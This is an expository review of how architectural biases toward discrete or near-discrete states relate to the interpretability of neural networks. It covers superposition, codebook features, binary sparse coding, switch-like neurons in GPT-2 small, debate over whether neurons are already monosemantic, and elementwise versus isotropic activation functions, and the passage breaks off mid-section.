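# Architectural bias toward discrete representations and the interpretability of neural networks

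## Continuous activations, discrete concepts and the argument for building in discreteness

An architectural bias toward discrete representations is a design feature of a neural network that pushes its internal states toward a limited number of separate values. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data instead of rules a programmer wrote, and its internal states normally vary continuously. Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms how such networks arrive at their outputs. People reason with separate, named concepts, such as "plural" or "football", while a network blends many pieces of information in long lists of numbers. Some researchers have therefore proposed networks with discrete states, in the hope that people will find them easier to read and correct.

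### Vectors, features and superposition

A neural network computes in layers of units called neurons, each of which outputs one number, its activation. The activations in a layer form a vector, which can be treated as a list of numbers or as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A language model, which predicts how a text continues, produces a vector at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes.

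Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares these activations to the memory of a running program. To understand a program's instructions, a reverse engineer first has to divide its memory into variables. The line y = x + 5 is useless to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. By the same reasoning, nobody can understand a network's weights (the fitted numbers that connect one layer to the next) without first splitting the activations into parts that make sense separately.

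Researchers call those parts features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation vector shifts along that direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out as "queen", as though royalty and gender each had a direction. The definition of a feature is not settled. Olah objects that defining it as "a property people can articulate" excludes properties humans don't understand, and that defining it as "any function of the input" allows arbitrary mixtures, such as a joint detector for cars and cats.

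If every feature lay along the axis of one neuron, we could interpret a network by labelling its neurons. The architecture somewhat encourages this alignment, because many layers apply an activation function to each neuron separately (the common ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero). This makes the neuron axes a privileged basis, meaning a set of directions that the architecture singles out. Even so, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one. Networks rely heavily on distributed representations, in which each concept involves many neurons and each neuron helps encode many concepts.

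One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which is simple enough to work through by hand, compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx. It then approximates the original list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a table of weights and b is a constant offset. In an example with two neurons and b set to zero, three unrelated features, "fire", "France" and "past tense", have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart.

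| Fire, France, past tense | Two neurons hold | Network reads back |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly because the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero. Without it, the first row would read 1, −0.5, −0.5. Two features that occur together are recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The first neuron computes fire minus half of France minus half of past tense. Nobody could label it with one word, since an activation of 0.5 could mean fire at half strength or fire and France both at full strength.

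The scheme works best when features are rare. If each of the three is independently absent from 90% of inputs, two or more occur together on 2.8% of inputs, compared with 50% if each is absent half the time. Elhage and colleagues found a corresponding pattern when they trained such models. With five features, two dimensions and features that were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When they made the features rare, it stored extra ones despite the interference. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where directions can be much closer to perpendicular than 120 degrees, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their small models' behavior carries over.

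### Discrete, near-discrete and sparse

A representation is discrete if its state can take only a finite number of separate values. By this definition, every network run on a computer is discrete, because computers store each activation in finitely many bits. The number of possible states therefore matters more in practice. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) reduces this number through vector quantization, which replaces a vector with the most similar entry (a code) in a finite learned list (the codebook). The paper notes that a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can carry 16,384 bits, whereas the choice of one code from a codebook of 10,000 fits in 14 bits. A team could inspect all 10,000 codes individually, which would be impossible for the 2^16,384 possible states of the original vector.

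A near-discrete state is continuous in principle, but in practice it clusters around a few separate values or works like a switch. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, shows how this can happen. Raising its input from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 6 to 7 moves the output only from 0.998 to 0.999. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, uses the same curve to argue that networks have always been capable of both continuous and near-discrete behaviour, and that training determines which one they use.

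Boleda instead calls a small part of a network near-discrete if it has a causal role in handling a single piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way, and concedes that this definition is fuzzy. Under this definition, near-discrete units are automatically interpretable, so finding one cannot count as evidence that discreteness makes networks interpretable. Defining the term by the values a state takes leaves that question open.

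Sparsity means that only a few units, codes or weights are non-zero, but it doesn't restrict the values of those few. A neuron that outputs exactly 0 on 99 inputs out of 100 is sparse, even if it can output any value, such as 0.37 or 2.81, on the remaining one. Discreteness restricts the values themselves, so a vector of 1,000 binary entries is discrete even when about half of them are on and it isn't sparse. *ISBC* (2026), a method that turns document vectors into binary codes, controls the two properties separately, with one setting for the number of binary entries in a code and another for the target number that are on. Codebook methods usually impose both conditions at once, which makes it hard to tell which one makes a result readable.

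### Where an inductive bias comes from

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data equally well. An inductive bias is whatever in the architecture or training makes the network favour some of these solutions over others. *From Priors to Predictions* (2025) describes inductive bias as a set of assumptions other than the data, most often built into the architecture in neural networks.

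The toy model of superposition shows how architecture, training loss and data each shape a network's representations. If the final ReLU is removed from the architecture, the network never superposes features, however rare they are. The training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, multiplies the error on each feature by that feature's importance, and so determines which features the network keeps when it cannot keep all of them. With the architecture and loss unchanged, making features rarer in the data is enough to turn a solution with features at right angles into one where they overlap. Strictly speaking, inductive bias excludes the influence of the data, but the statistics of the training set can affect the solution as strongly as a design choice can.

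Architecture, loss and data differ in how strongly they enforce discreteness. An architecture with a codebook makes intermediate values impossible. A loss can only penalize them. A penalty on activation size, for example, leaves many activations small but not exactly zero. Data can only make separate states useful to the network.

A network can also have a strong inductive bias without discrete states. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) describes transferring the preferences of a Bayesian model, which weighs structured symbolic hypotheses by their probability, to a neural network. The network came to favour the same hypotheses and learned quickly, while its internal states remained continuous vectors. Building in discrete states therefore needs a justification other than a preference for rule-like solutions, and the usual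 one is that discrete states are easier to read.

### The argument in four premises

The case for building in discreteness appears in the literature in pieces. What follows is a reconstruction, and no single author argues for all of it in this form:

1. People mostly use concepts as separate categories.
2. People can list finitely many on-or-off states, inspect each one through examples and swap one for another exactly, whereas a continuous feature is never fully off.
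3. A network forced to use such states will tend to give them reusable, concept-like meanings.
4. The cost in performance and generality is bearable.

Tamkin and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They claim that on-or-off states have practical advantages, that codes tend to represent useful, separate concepts, and that the loss of performance is modest. They start from the software engineering practice of keeping separate concerns in separate places, and complain that a network's continuous state leaves every feature active to some degree. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) starts from a similar complaint, that continuous states have no built-in vocabulary, and proposes a discrete layer between a model and whatever tool people use to interpret it. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) reports that researchers consider discrete representations essential for understanding AI models.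 *From Priors to Predictions* supports the premise about human concepts by citing Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) and Dietrich and Markman (2003), who hold that human thought is compositional, stable and precise. Olah makes a narrower version of the same point when he remarks that people think of program memory as discrete variables.

Discrete codes have practical advantages, though these are usually slightly overstated. If a continuous feature has a value of 0.52, Tamkin and colleagues ask whether the feature is present, and whether a higher value would mean that the network is more certain of it or that the input contains more of it. Neither question arises for a code that is either on or off. Discrete codes also simplify interventions, which are deliberate changes to an internal state to test whether behaviour changes as an interpretation predicts. An experimenter can swap codes without having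 to try different strengths, as they must when adding a continuous direction to a layer. A code that is off also contributes exactly zero, which prevents one form of leakage, where information passes through a supposedly interpretable unit without being part of its stated meaning.

The description "never fully off" is too strong for networks with ReLU neurons, which often output exact zeros. It better fits features in superposition. In the example above, the activation along the France direction is −0.5 when only fire is present, until the ReLU sets it to zero. Discrete layers can also have too many states for people to list. A layer that uses one code at a time from a codebook of 10,000 has 10,000 states, but one that adds up eight codes at a time has about 10^27. People can still list the codes, but understanding the layer from that list assumes that each code means the same thing regardless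 of which other codes are active.

*Neural Concept Binder* acknowledges that continuous encodings are easier to optimise and that learning discrete ones remains hard. Networks are trained by following gradients, and a hard choice between two codes provides no usable gradient, so designers have to use an approximation. Tamkin and colleagues report only modest drops in performance on one artificial dataset and two collections of English text. These results are encouraging, but three datasets are much weaker evidence that the finding generalises.

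### How discrete are human concepts?

Boleda reviews how far language consists of separate categories, which depends on the part of language. Grammatical agreement is largely discrete. English allows "a student is crossing the street" but not "a student are crossing the street", and there is no intermediate form. Reference is discrete too. At least two people are named Elizabeth Blackburn, a Nobel laureate and a judge in Florida, and whether a sentence about winning the prize is true depends on which of them it refers to. Word meaning is less discrete. No firm rule determines when to write "fast" and when to write "swift", and most words have many senses that are hard to tell apart.

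Even the parts of language that look discrete have exceptions. Either "is" or "are" can follow "a group of students from New Zealand", because the meaning of "group" affects verb agreement. "Not unhappy" does not mean "happy", although negation seems binary in sentences like "I will not come to lunch". Boleda also argues that most linguistic formalisms are still discrete because of methodological limitations. If this is right, the discrete symbols in grammars are weaker evidence about human concepts than they appear to be. *From Priors to Predictions* similarly cautions that success in describing human reasoning with discrete symbols does not show that the brain stores it in that form.

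But the premise can hold even if the brain is not discrete, because labelling a network's units only requires concepts that people treat as categories. "Plural subject" is clearly one, but sentiment varies by degree. A review can be faintly or warmly approving, and an on-or-off unit forces a cut-off somewhere. Tamkin and colleagues share this concern and suggest that a network could activate several codes at once or use different codes for different degrees. Either would preserve the information, but the reader would then have to find the group of codes that together carry the meaning. The difficulty is greater for quantities that are continuous by nature, such as a position on a circle.

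### Why a finite code need not be readable

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that discrete states are meaningful because an observer can list, inspect and swap them. An observer can do the same with the states of any finite code, including a meaningless one.

The three features from earlier show this on a small scale. If each feature is either present or absent, there are eight possible inputs, but the two neurons can take only seven different pairs of values, because "none of the three" and "all of the three" both produce (0, 0). This representation is fully discrete, so one can list all seven states, look up the inputs that produce each one and replace one state with another exactly. But the neurons are as polysemantic as before, and (0, 0) stands for two opposite situations.

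Larger codes can be arbitrary in other ways. A library that numbers its books in order of arrival has a finite and exact system, but you can't tell a book's subject from its number. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a network might spread features over combinations of codes, so that codes 1 and 2 together represent happiness while codes 1 and 3 together represent cars. It might also use one code for several features, which they observed in their own models. In a plain-language summary of the work, the Stanford AI Lab concedes that many codes in the larger language model look uninterpretable at a glance.

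In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) test more directly whether on-or-off values make features easier to interpret. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into a large set of rarely active features, and forced each feature's activation to be either 0 or 1. The features became more interpretable on average, but the original activations were reconstructed less accurately. Binary coding also produced more features that were active extremely often and had no recognisable meaning. When the interpretability scores were adjusted for how often features were active, the continuous versions did slightly better. This counts against the idea that on-or-off values make features interpretable, at least when the features are already sparse.

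Discrete tokens sometimes need a separate decoder to make their meaning clear. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) converts the continuous intermediate steps of a reasoning model into discrete tokens that are not words, and uses an auxiliary decoder to make them easier to interpret. *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (2017) distinguishes human-interpretable representations, in which each dimension has a specific meaning, from decodable ones, which may be obscure but whose content can still be recovered by a translation procedure. Discrete tokens that rely on a decoder seem to belong to the decodable kind, as do many ordinary continuous vectors.

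Something about training would have to make the discrete codes correspond to human concepts. A limit on the number of codes per input could plausibly do this, because training would then favor codes for distinctions that recur and help with the task. In language, people have already named many such distinctions. But a code may still not match a human concept, because training also favors grouping inputs that call for the same next step, whether or not a person would see any similarity between them. The premise that codes have concept-like meanings is therefore an empirical claim that needs separate evidence for each architecture.

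### How researchers measure interpretability

The most direct measure is a rating. A person, or now often another language model, reads passages on which a unit was active and judges whether they share a describable theme. Ratings depend heavily on the choice of passages. Quirke and colleagues note that many sparse autoencoder features make sense only at high activation strengths. A rater who sees only the strongest examples will therefore overestimate how interpretable these features are.

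A stricter approach treats the unit as a detector. Precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and recall is the share of all true cases that it detects. A unit that fires on 100 tokens, 90 of which are names of months, has a precision of 90% as a month detector. If the text contains 300 names of months, its recall is 30%. A unit can raise its precision by firing rarely, so a fair comparison holds recall fixed. Tamkin and colleagues made this comparison in a task where they knew the true categories, and found an average precision of 97.1% for codes against 70.5% for the best matching neurons. For natural text, they used search patterns in place of the true categories. They wrote these patterns for codes that already looked interpretable, which they admit could favour the codes slightly.

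Ratings and precision both measure correlation, and a unit may track past tense perfectly without affecting the rest of the network. Interventions test for an effect by changing the unit and observing the output. In one case that Boleda cites, changing a single neuron in a translation model turned the French verb from past to present, as one would expect if the neuron carried tense. A successful intervention still does not establish that the unit has one meaning, since swapping two unreadable codes also changes the output repeatably. The change in output also has to match a prediction made from the unit's label.

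Researchers also measure how much of the network a task requires. A circuit is a set of units and connections in the network that carries out a particular computation, and a smaller circuit leaves less to explain. But a circuit's size can be hard to determine. Boleda describes the work of Wang and colleagues (2023), who traced how the language model GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they disabled the components that copy the right name to the output, the circuit still partly worked because other components took over the copying. The size of that circuit therefore depends on whether researchers count these backup components.

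## Discrete-like behaviour in ordinary trained networks

The more often ordinary training produces discrete states, the less an architectural bias toward them can add. Evidence of such states is easy to misread, because a neuron with one clear function can still take a continuous range of values, and a network's answer can change abruptly even when its internal activations change smoothly.

### Grammar in language models

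Boleda argues that language models have learned switch-like behaviour for the parts of language that are switch-like, above all grammar. Because networks can behave in both graded and switch-like ways, she looks at what trained models do. She judges near-discreteness by a unit's interpretable causal role rather than by the values it takes.

Bau and colleagues (2019) identified the neuron that switched a French verb from past to present tense. It belongs to a translation model of the generation before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They also altered a neuron to change the gender of the Spanish for "the interested parties", which turned the feminine "las partes interesadas" into the masculine "los partidos interesados". The edit also narrowed the meaning, because "partidos" can only mean political parties.

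Similar units exist in transformers. In the language model RoBERTa, neuron 624 of layer 9 responds to verbs in the simple past. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, also specialise. One head in BERT links "its" to "plant" in "its giant Renton, Walsh, plant", although five tokens separate the two words. Another head spreads its attention broadly and has no clear interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found some of the same grammatical neurons in separately trained copies of one model. Boleda takes this as a sign that training on language data tends to produce such neurons.

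Such units seem to be a minority, at least among attention heads. Boleda cites a hand-annotated survey of GPT-2 small in which about 90% of the heads responded to several unrelated things. She stresses the other 10%, because the network could have distributed everything and did not. That is a fair argument against the view that networks are purely continuous, but it offers little help in interpreting a whole network. Even within grammar, the translation model spread gender and number over more neurons than tense. Her review also concentrates on grammar, where discrete behaviour is most likely, so we can't use it to estimate what share of a model is near-discrete.

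These examples also do not establish that the neurons' values cluster. A French verb has to appear in some tense, so even if a tense neuron were fully graded and an experimenter slowly turned it up or down, the translation would still jump from one form to the other at some point. Researchers have to examine the internal state directly to learn whether it is discrete too.

### Continuous inputs and discrete answers

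Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, studied networks small enough to analyse in detail. Each input consisted of two angles, each anywhere on a circle. An angle counted as 1 if it fell in one half of the circle and 0 if it fell in the other. The network had to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two is 1. The inputs were continuous, but the correct answer depended on only two bits.

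The network received the sine and cosine of each angle. With the boundaries at 0 and 180 degrees, only the sign of each sine matters, and a trained network with four hidden neurons had weights close to zero on both cosines. When Brandon and colleagues changed an angle slightly, the hidden activations moved a long way if the angle was near a boundary and very little otherwise.

Suppose a neuron outputs tanh(5 sin θ), where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. When θ goes from −5 to 5 degrees, the output rises from −0.41 to 0.41, but when θ goes from 60 to 70 degrees, it changes by only about 0.0002. The output is close to −1 over most of one half-circle and close to 1 over most of the other, with intermediate values in a thin band around the boundary. This is near-discreteness in the strict sense, since the values themselves cluster.

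In networks with two hidden layers, the first layer did this sorting and the later computation applied the logic to the sorted values, so a person could read the network in two steps. A network with only one hidden layer performed about as well but mixed the two steps together, so a network can give discrete answers without having a readable intermediate stage.

The size of the initial random weights also mattered. Brandon and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden neurons and withheld one region of angles. Only the networks that started with small weights gave correct answers in that region. In a simpler linear version of the task, the mathematics shows why. Training increases the weights on the useful sines but leaves those on the irrelevant cosines unchanged, so the cosines have almost no influence if their weights start near zero. Large initial weights scatter every input across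 many dimensions, and the network can fit its training examples without reducing that scatter. A small starting scale is thus an inductive bias toward near-discrete states, and a designer can set it without adding a codebook or any other discrete component.

Adding noise to the training inputs made the representation less sharply curved and the network's output probabilities less extreme. This makes sense because a noisy angle near a boundary could belong to either side. The experiment favours discretisation in a way that most tasks don't, because the network needs to keep only two bits.

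### Positions stored as regions

Position in space is a harder test because it has no natural categories. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied Dora-VAE, a model that compresses a 3D object into a set of vectors and rebuilds the shape from them. They used 4,096 vectors of 64 numbers per object, with each vector tied to one sampled point of the object. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to describe every vector with about eight active features out of 512.

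Miao and colleagues found that most features were active when a point's position fell within certain stripes across an axis. Such a feature showed that the point lay in a certain region, but its strength did not indicate where in that region. Some features covered several separate stripes, much as one digit of a binary number is 1 for several separate ranges of values. In principle, three features could have represented the position instead, one per axis, each growing stronger as the point moved along its axis.

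To test whether the model used these features, the researchers removed them gradually, in steps of 5%. They removed 16 features from each of 53,000 objects, for a total of 848,000 removals. The reconstruction error typically followed an S-shaped curve, with a steep rise between two flatter stretches. Parts of the object vanished from one place and appeared in another without sliding between them. In one case, the researchers replaced a feature for one region of the vertical axis with a feature for another. The affected parts moved and kept their local shape, as expected if the features represent those regions.

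Miao and colleagues propose that the cause is how training updates a feature. They describe a feature by its presence (how strongly it is active) and its identity (its direction, which carries its meaning). The update to the direction is proportional to the presence, so a feature with a presence of 0 gets no update. They infer that training favours features that are strongly present whenever they are present at all. They also expect training to keep presence away from the steep part of the error curve, where a small disturbance does the most damage. For the most influential features, the steepest points did cluster around the middle of the range. For features with little influence, the steepest points formed two symmetrical groups, which Miao and colleagues attribute to interference from superposition.

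The first half of this explanation accounts for why features are strong, but not why they are discrete. A feature whose strength ranged from 2 to 6 would also receive large updates without being discrete. The second half helps explain discreteness because it gives a reason for intermediate values to be rare.

The stripes may also have other sources. Dora-VAE receives its points through a positional encoding, which usually turns each coordinate into a set of waves that are already striped. The sparse autoencoder may also contribute, because a limit of about eight features per vector favours dividing a continuous range into pieces. The removals partly address this concern, since they changed Dora-VAE's own output. But Dora-VAE builds its shapes by predicting whether each location is occupied, and a yes-or-no output can make parts vanish suddenly even when the underlying state changes gradually,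 as with the French verb.

### A routing switch in GPT-2 small

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, a single-author preprint, Balogh (2026) looks for neurons that act like switches in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The paper reports the neurons' values in enough detail to check whether they cluster. Each of the model's 12 layers contains an MLP, a block of 3,072 neurons that processes every token separately. These neurons use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that outputs almost zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves strongly positive ones nearly unchanged. Balogh counts a neuron as firing when its output exceeds 0.1.

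Balogh first measured how much each token needs the MLP's nonlinear processing, using the error left by the best linear approximation to the MLP. In the last layer, seven neurons fired on 75% to 99% of the tokens with the smallest error but on only 16% to 26% of those with the largest. Neuron 2123 did the reverse, firing on 0.4% of the first group and 80.7% of the second. Balogh calls the seven neurons "default-ON" and neuron 2123 the exception handler. He interprets agreement among the seven as a sign that the token needs little processing.

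The table groups 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text by how many of the seven fired. The last column shows how removing the whole MLP changes perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token.

| Default neurons firing | Share of tokens | Exception neuron fires | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 31.6% |
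| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The MLP clearly matters more in the top rows. But the damage from removing it declines gradually from row to row, so the pattern looks less like a two-way switch than the paper's wording suggests.

Balogh reports that the exception neuron is 93% to 98% mutually exclusive with each default neuron. This score is the share of tokens on which only one neuron of a pair fires, out of all tokens on which at least one does. Two unrelated neurons can also score high if one fires often and the other rarely. The exception neuron, 2123, fires on 11.3% of tokens and default neuron 2 on 78.3%, so they would score about 89% if they were unrelated, compared with the 95.7% observed. Neuron 2 still fires on about a third of the tokens that activate the exception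 neuron, which is far below the 78% expected by chance but too often for the "hard IF/ELSE" that the paper describes.

Balogh ran controls that partly address this. Out of 1,000 random sets of neurons with broadly similar firing rates, 220 had higher exclusivity than the real set, so he concedes that exclusivity is partly a matter of base rates. The real set's range in the third column was about 94 percentage points, while the largest range among the random sets was 53.5. In an untrained copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, neuron 2123 fired on about 78% of tokens however many of the seven fired, and average exclusivity fell to 81.7%. Training therefore produced the pattern, and GELU alone does not. Both controls somewhat favour his finding, because the real eight neurons were the most striking of 3,072 while the comparison sets were random, and because neuron 2123 is an arbitrary neuron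 in the untrained copy.

He also tested whether on-or-off values are enough to predict which tokens need the MLP, using another group of eight neurons, only one of which belongs to the default seven. A simple classifier identified the most nonlinear quarter of tokens with 79.2% accuracy from binary values and 78.8% from the full continuous values. But a classifier that always answered "not in the top quarter" would score about 75%, so the neurons added only about four points in either form, which left little accuracy for binarising to remove. Binarising did lose information when the task was to predict the size of the MLP's output, where the continuous values accounted for 36% of the variation (R² = 0.36) and the binary ones for 22%.

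Balogh repeated the analysis with different firing thresholds and found the same ordering each time, which he presents as a sign of robustness. But the default neurons' average firing rate fell from 79.2% at a threshold of 0.01 to 50.9% at 0.5 and 23.4% at 1.0, so more than half of their outputs lie between 0.01 and 1. If the outputs clustered near two values, such as 0 and 2, the firing rate would be the same at all three thresholds. These neurons have an off state, but their outputs when on vary continuously, so they are closer to sparse than to discrete.

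Neuron 2123 does not meet Boleda's definition either, because it has no measurable causal role. Switching it off changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh compares it to a display that shows the vote count without affecting the election. A monitoring tool could still read the neuron, but nobody could use it to steer the model.

The pattern appears in some form in only six of the 12 layers and is absent from layers 4 to 6. Balogh did not find it in the two larger GPT-2 models he tried, but he looked at the same neuron numbers there, and neurons with the same number in different models are unrelated. The larger models may have exception neurons of their own. He also suggests that a small MLP may have to switch sharply because it lacks the capacity for anything smoother, in which case the pattern would fade as models grow.

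### One main meaning per neuron

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern language models already have one main job. This is the most optimistic account of ordinary networks, but it concerns what neurons mean, and their values remain continuous. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI start-up, and helped to establish the opposite view earlier in his career.

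A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate "poles". It classified roughly 90% of poles as having one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% as having two related jobs. The remaining 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model.

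Much of the argument depends on reinterpreting neurons that seemed impossible to interpret. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It helped convince researchers that networks represent unrelated things in the same neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. It also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

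Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain neurons whose responses no single description covers. Such a neuron starts with one pattern and, as training continues, adds neighbouring patterns, each related to the last. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These responses seem arbitrary unless one knows the order in which the neuron learned them. Superposition would predict something different, since it allows a network to combine features merely because they rarely occur together.

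He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved version. If others confirm this, it would be an example of an architectural bias toward readable neurons without discrete values. He found the same result across a 300-fold range of model sizes, though smaller versions had more general neurons, such as a single neuron for cars where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car.

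Readable neurons would not show whether networks use superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A network with two neurons might represent two features as directions at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though the network had no more features than dimensions.

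Many readers compared the 90% with a figure from 2023, when a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 1.7% is for GPT-2 XL, and the 90% is for a much newer model. Comparing the 1.7% with the 70% for GPT-2 XL removes that difference, but the tools and the standard for success also changed. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about four points either way, so the main uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning.

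Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay sets that standard too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also doubts that anyone could guarantee they had fully described what a neuron does, because a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something quite different in combination with another neuron. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

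Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on thresholds, especially on how weak an activation one still considers. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one meaning or three is partly a matter of taste. A determined reader can find a common theme in almost any set of examples, so a better test is whether a description predicts something new.

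In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and a description could pass while missing a rare second role. In a harder test, simulating the neuron token by token from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off, counting only strong activations. The paper reports that most neurons have a single role or one that dominates causally, but some are polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second role for tornadoes.

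The focus on strong activations matters because Tigges and colleagues also report that the model can do without most weak ones. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero for each token, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. The model is a mixture of experts, which runs only some of its subnetworks on each token, and the 92.2% covers only neurons in those subnetworks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, holding the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it had to keep per token rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction would therefore involve more neurons in the larger model, even if every one had a clear meaning.

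These neurons are still graded rather than discrete. According to Cammarata, the Titanic neuron activates strongly for the ship itself and weakly for looser associations, and rounding every activation to on or off would erase that difference. If the audits hold up, ordinary networks with graded activations already provide much of the readability that discrete architectures are supposed to supply. Discrete codes would then need another advantage to justify their use, such as allowing exact edits or removing the weak activations that make a neuron's meaning so hard to pin down.

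## Activation functions that favour separate directions

Cammarata argues that most neurons in an ordinary language model have one main role. If so, something must align the model's features with its neurons, because a layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 axes but infinitely many other directions, and features would almost never fall along the axes by chance. One likely cause is the activation function, the nonlinear step that a layer applies to its values. Changing this function is about the mildest way to introduce an architectural bias, because the network keeps its size and connections and its activations remain continuous.

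### Why the neuron axes are special

Where a network passes a vector from one layer to the next through weights alone, the neuron axes have no special status. We could rotate every such vector by 30 degrees and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation without changing the network's outputs. Each neuron would then hold a different mixture of information, so no neuron would have a fixed meaning. In their work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues call such axes a non-privileged basis. Word embeddings, the vectors in which a language model first stores each token, are an example. Researchers can still look for meaningful directions in them, but have no reason to start with the axes.

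An activation function that works neuron by neuron removes this freedom. With two neurons, for example, tanh turns the vector (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76). If we first rotate (1, 1) by 45 degrees so that it lies along the first axis, it becomes (1.41, 0), and tanh turns that into (0.89, 0). Rotating back gives (0.63, 0.63) instead of (0.76, 0.76). The rotation changes what the network computes, so the neuron axes form a privileged basis.

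A privileged basis does not guarantee that features will lie along the axes. Elhage and colleagues treat such a basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, and features in their toy models often lie off the axes. Measuring how strongly an activation function draws a network's representations toward particular directions requires comparing it with a similar function that has no preferred directions.

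### Two versions of tanh

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, made this comparison with two versions of tanh. The usual elementwise version applies tanh to each neuron separately. The isotropic version applies it to the length of the whole vector and leaves the direction alone:

f(x) = tanh(|x|) · x/|x|

This amounts to rotating the vector onto an axis, applying ordinary tanh and rotating it back. The result therefore matches that of ordinary tanh for vectors along an axis and differs for all others.

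| Input | Elementwise tanh | Isotropic tanh |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0.96, 0) | (0.96, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0.76, 0.76) | (0.63, 0.63) |
| (2, 0.5) | (0.96, 0.46) | (0.94, 0.23) |

In the last row, the input points 14 degrees away from the first axis. Elementwise tanh increases this angle to 26 degrees, while isotropic tanh keeps it at 14.

Bird describes the difference in terms of symmetry. Elementwise functions are permutation equivariant, so swapping two neurons' inputs only swaps their outputs. With elementwise tanh, negating a neuron's input also negates its output. Isotropic tanh is orthogonally equivariant, so rotating or reflecting the input rotates or reflects the output in the same way. There are finitely many ways to reorder a layer's neurons and flip their signs, but its rotations form a continuous range. Bird hypothesised that a function with only the finite symmetry would push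 representations into separate clusters, and that a function with the continuous symmetry would not.

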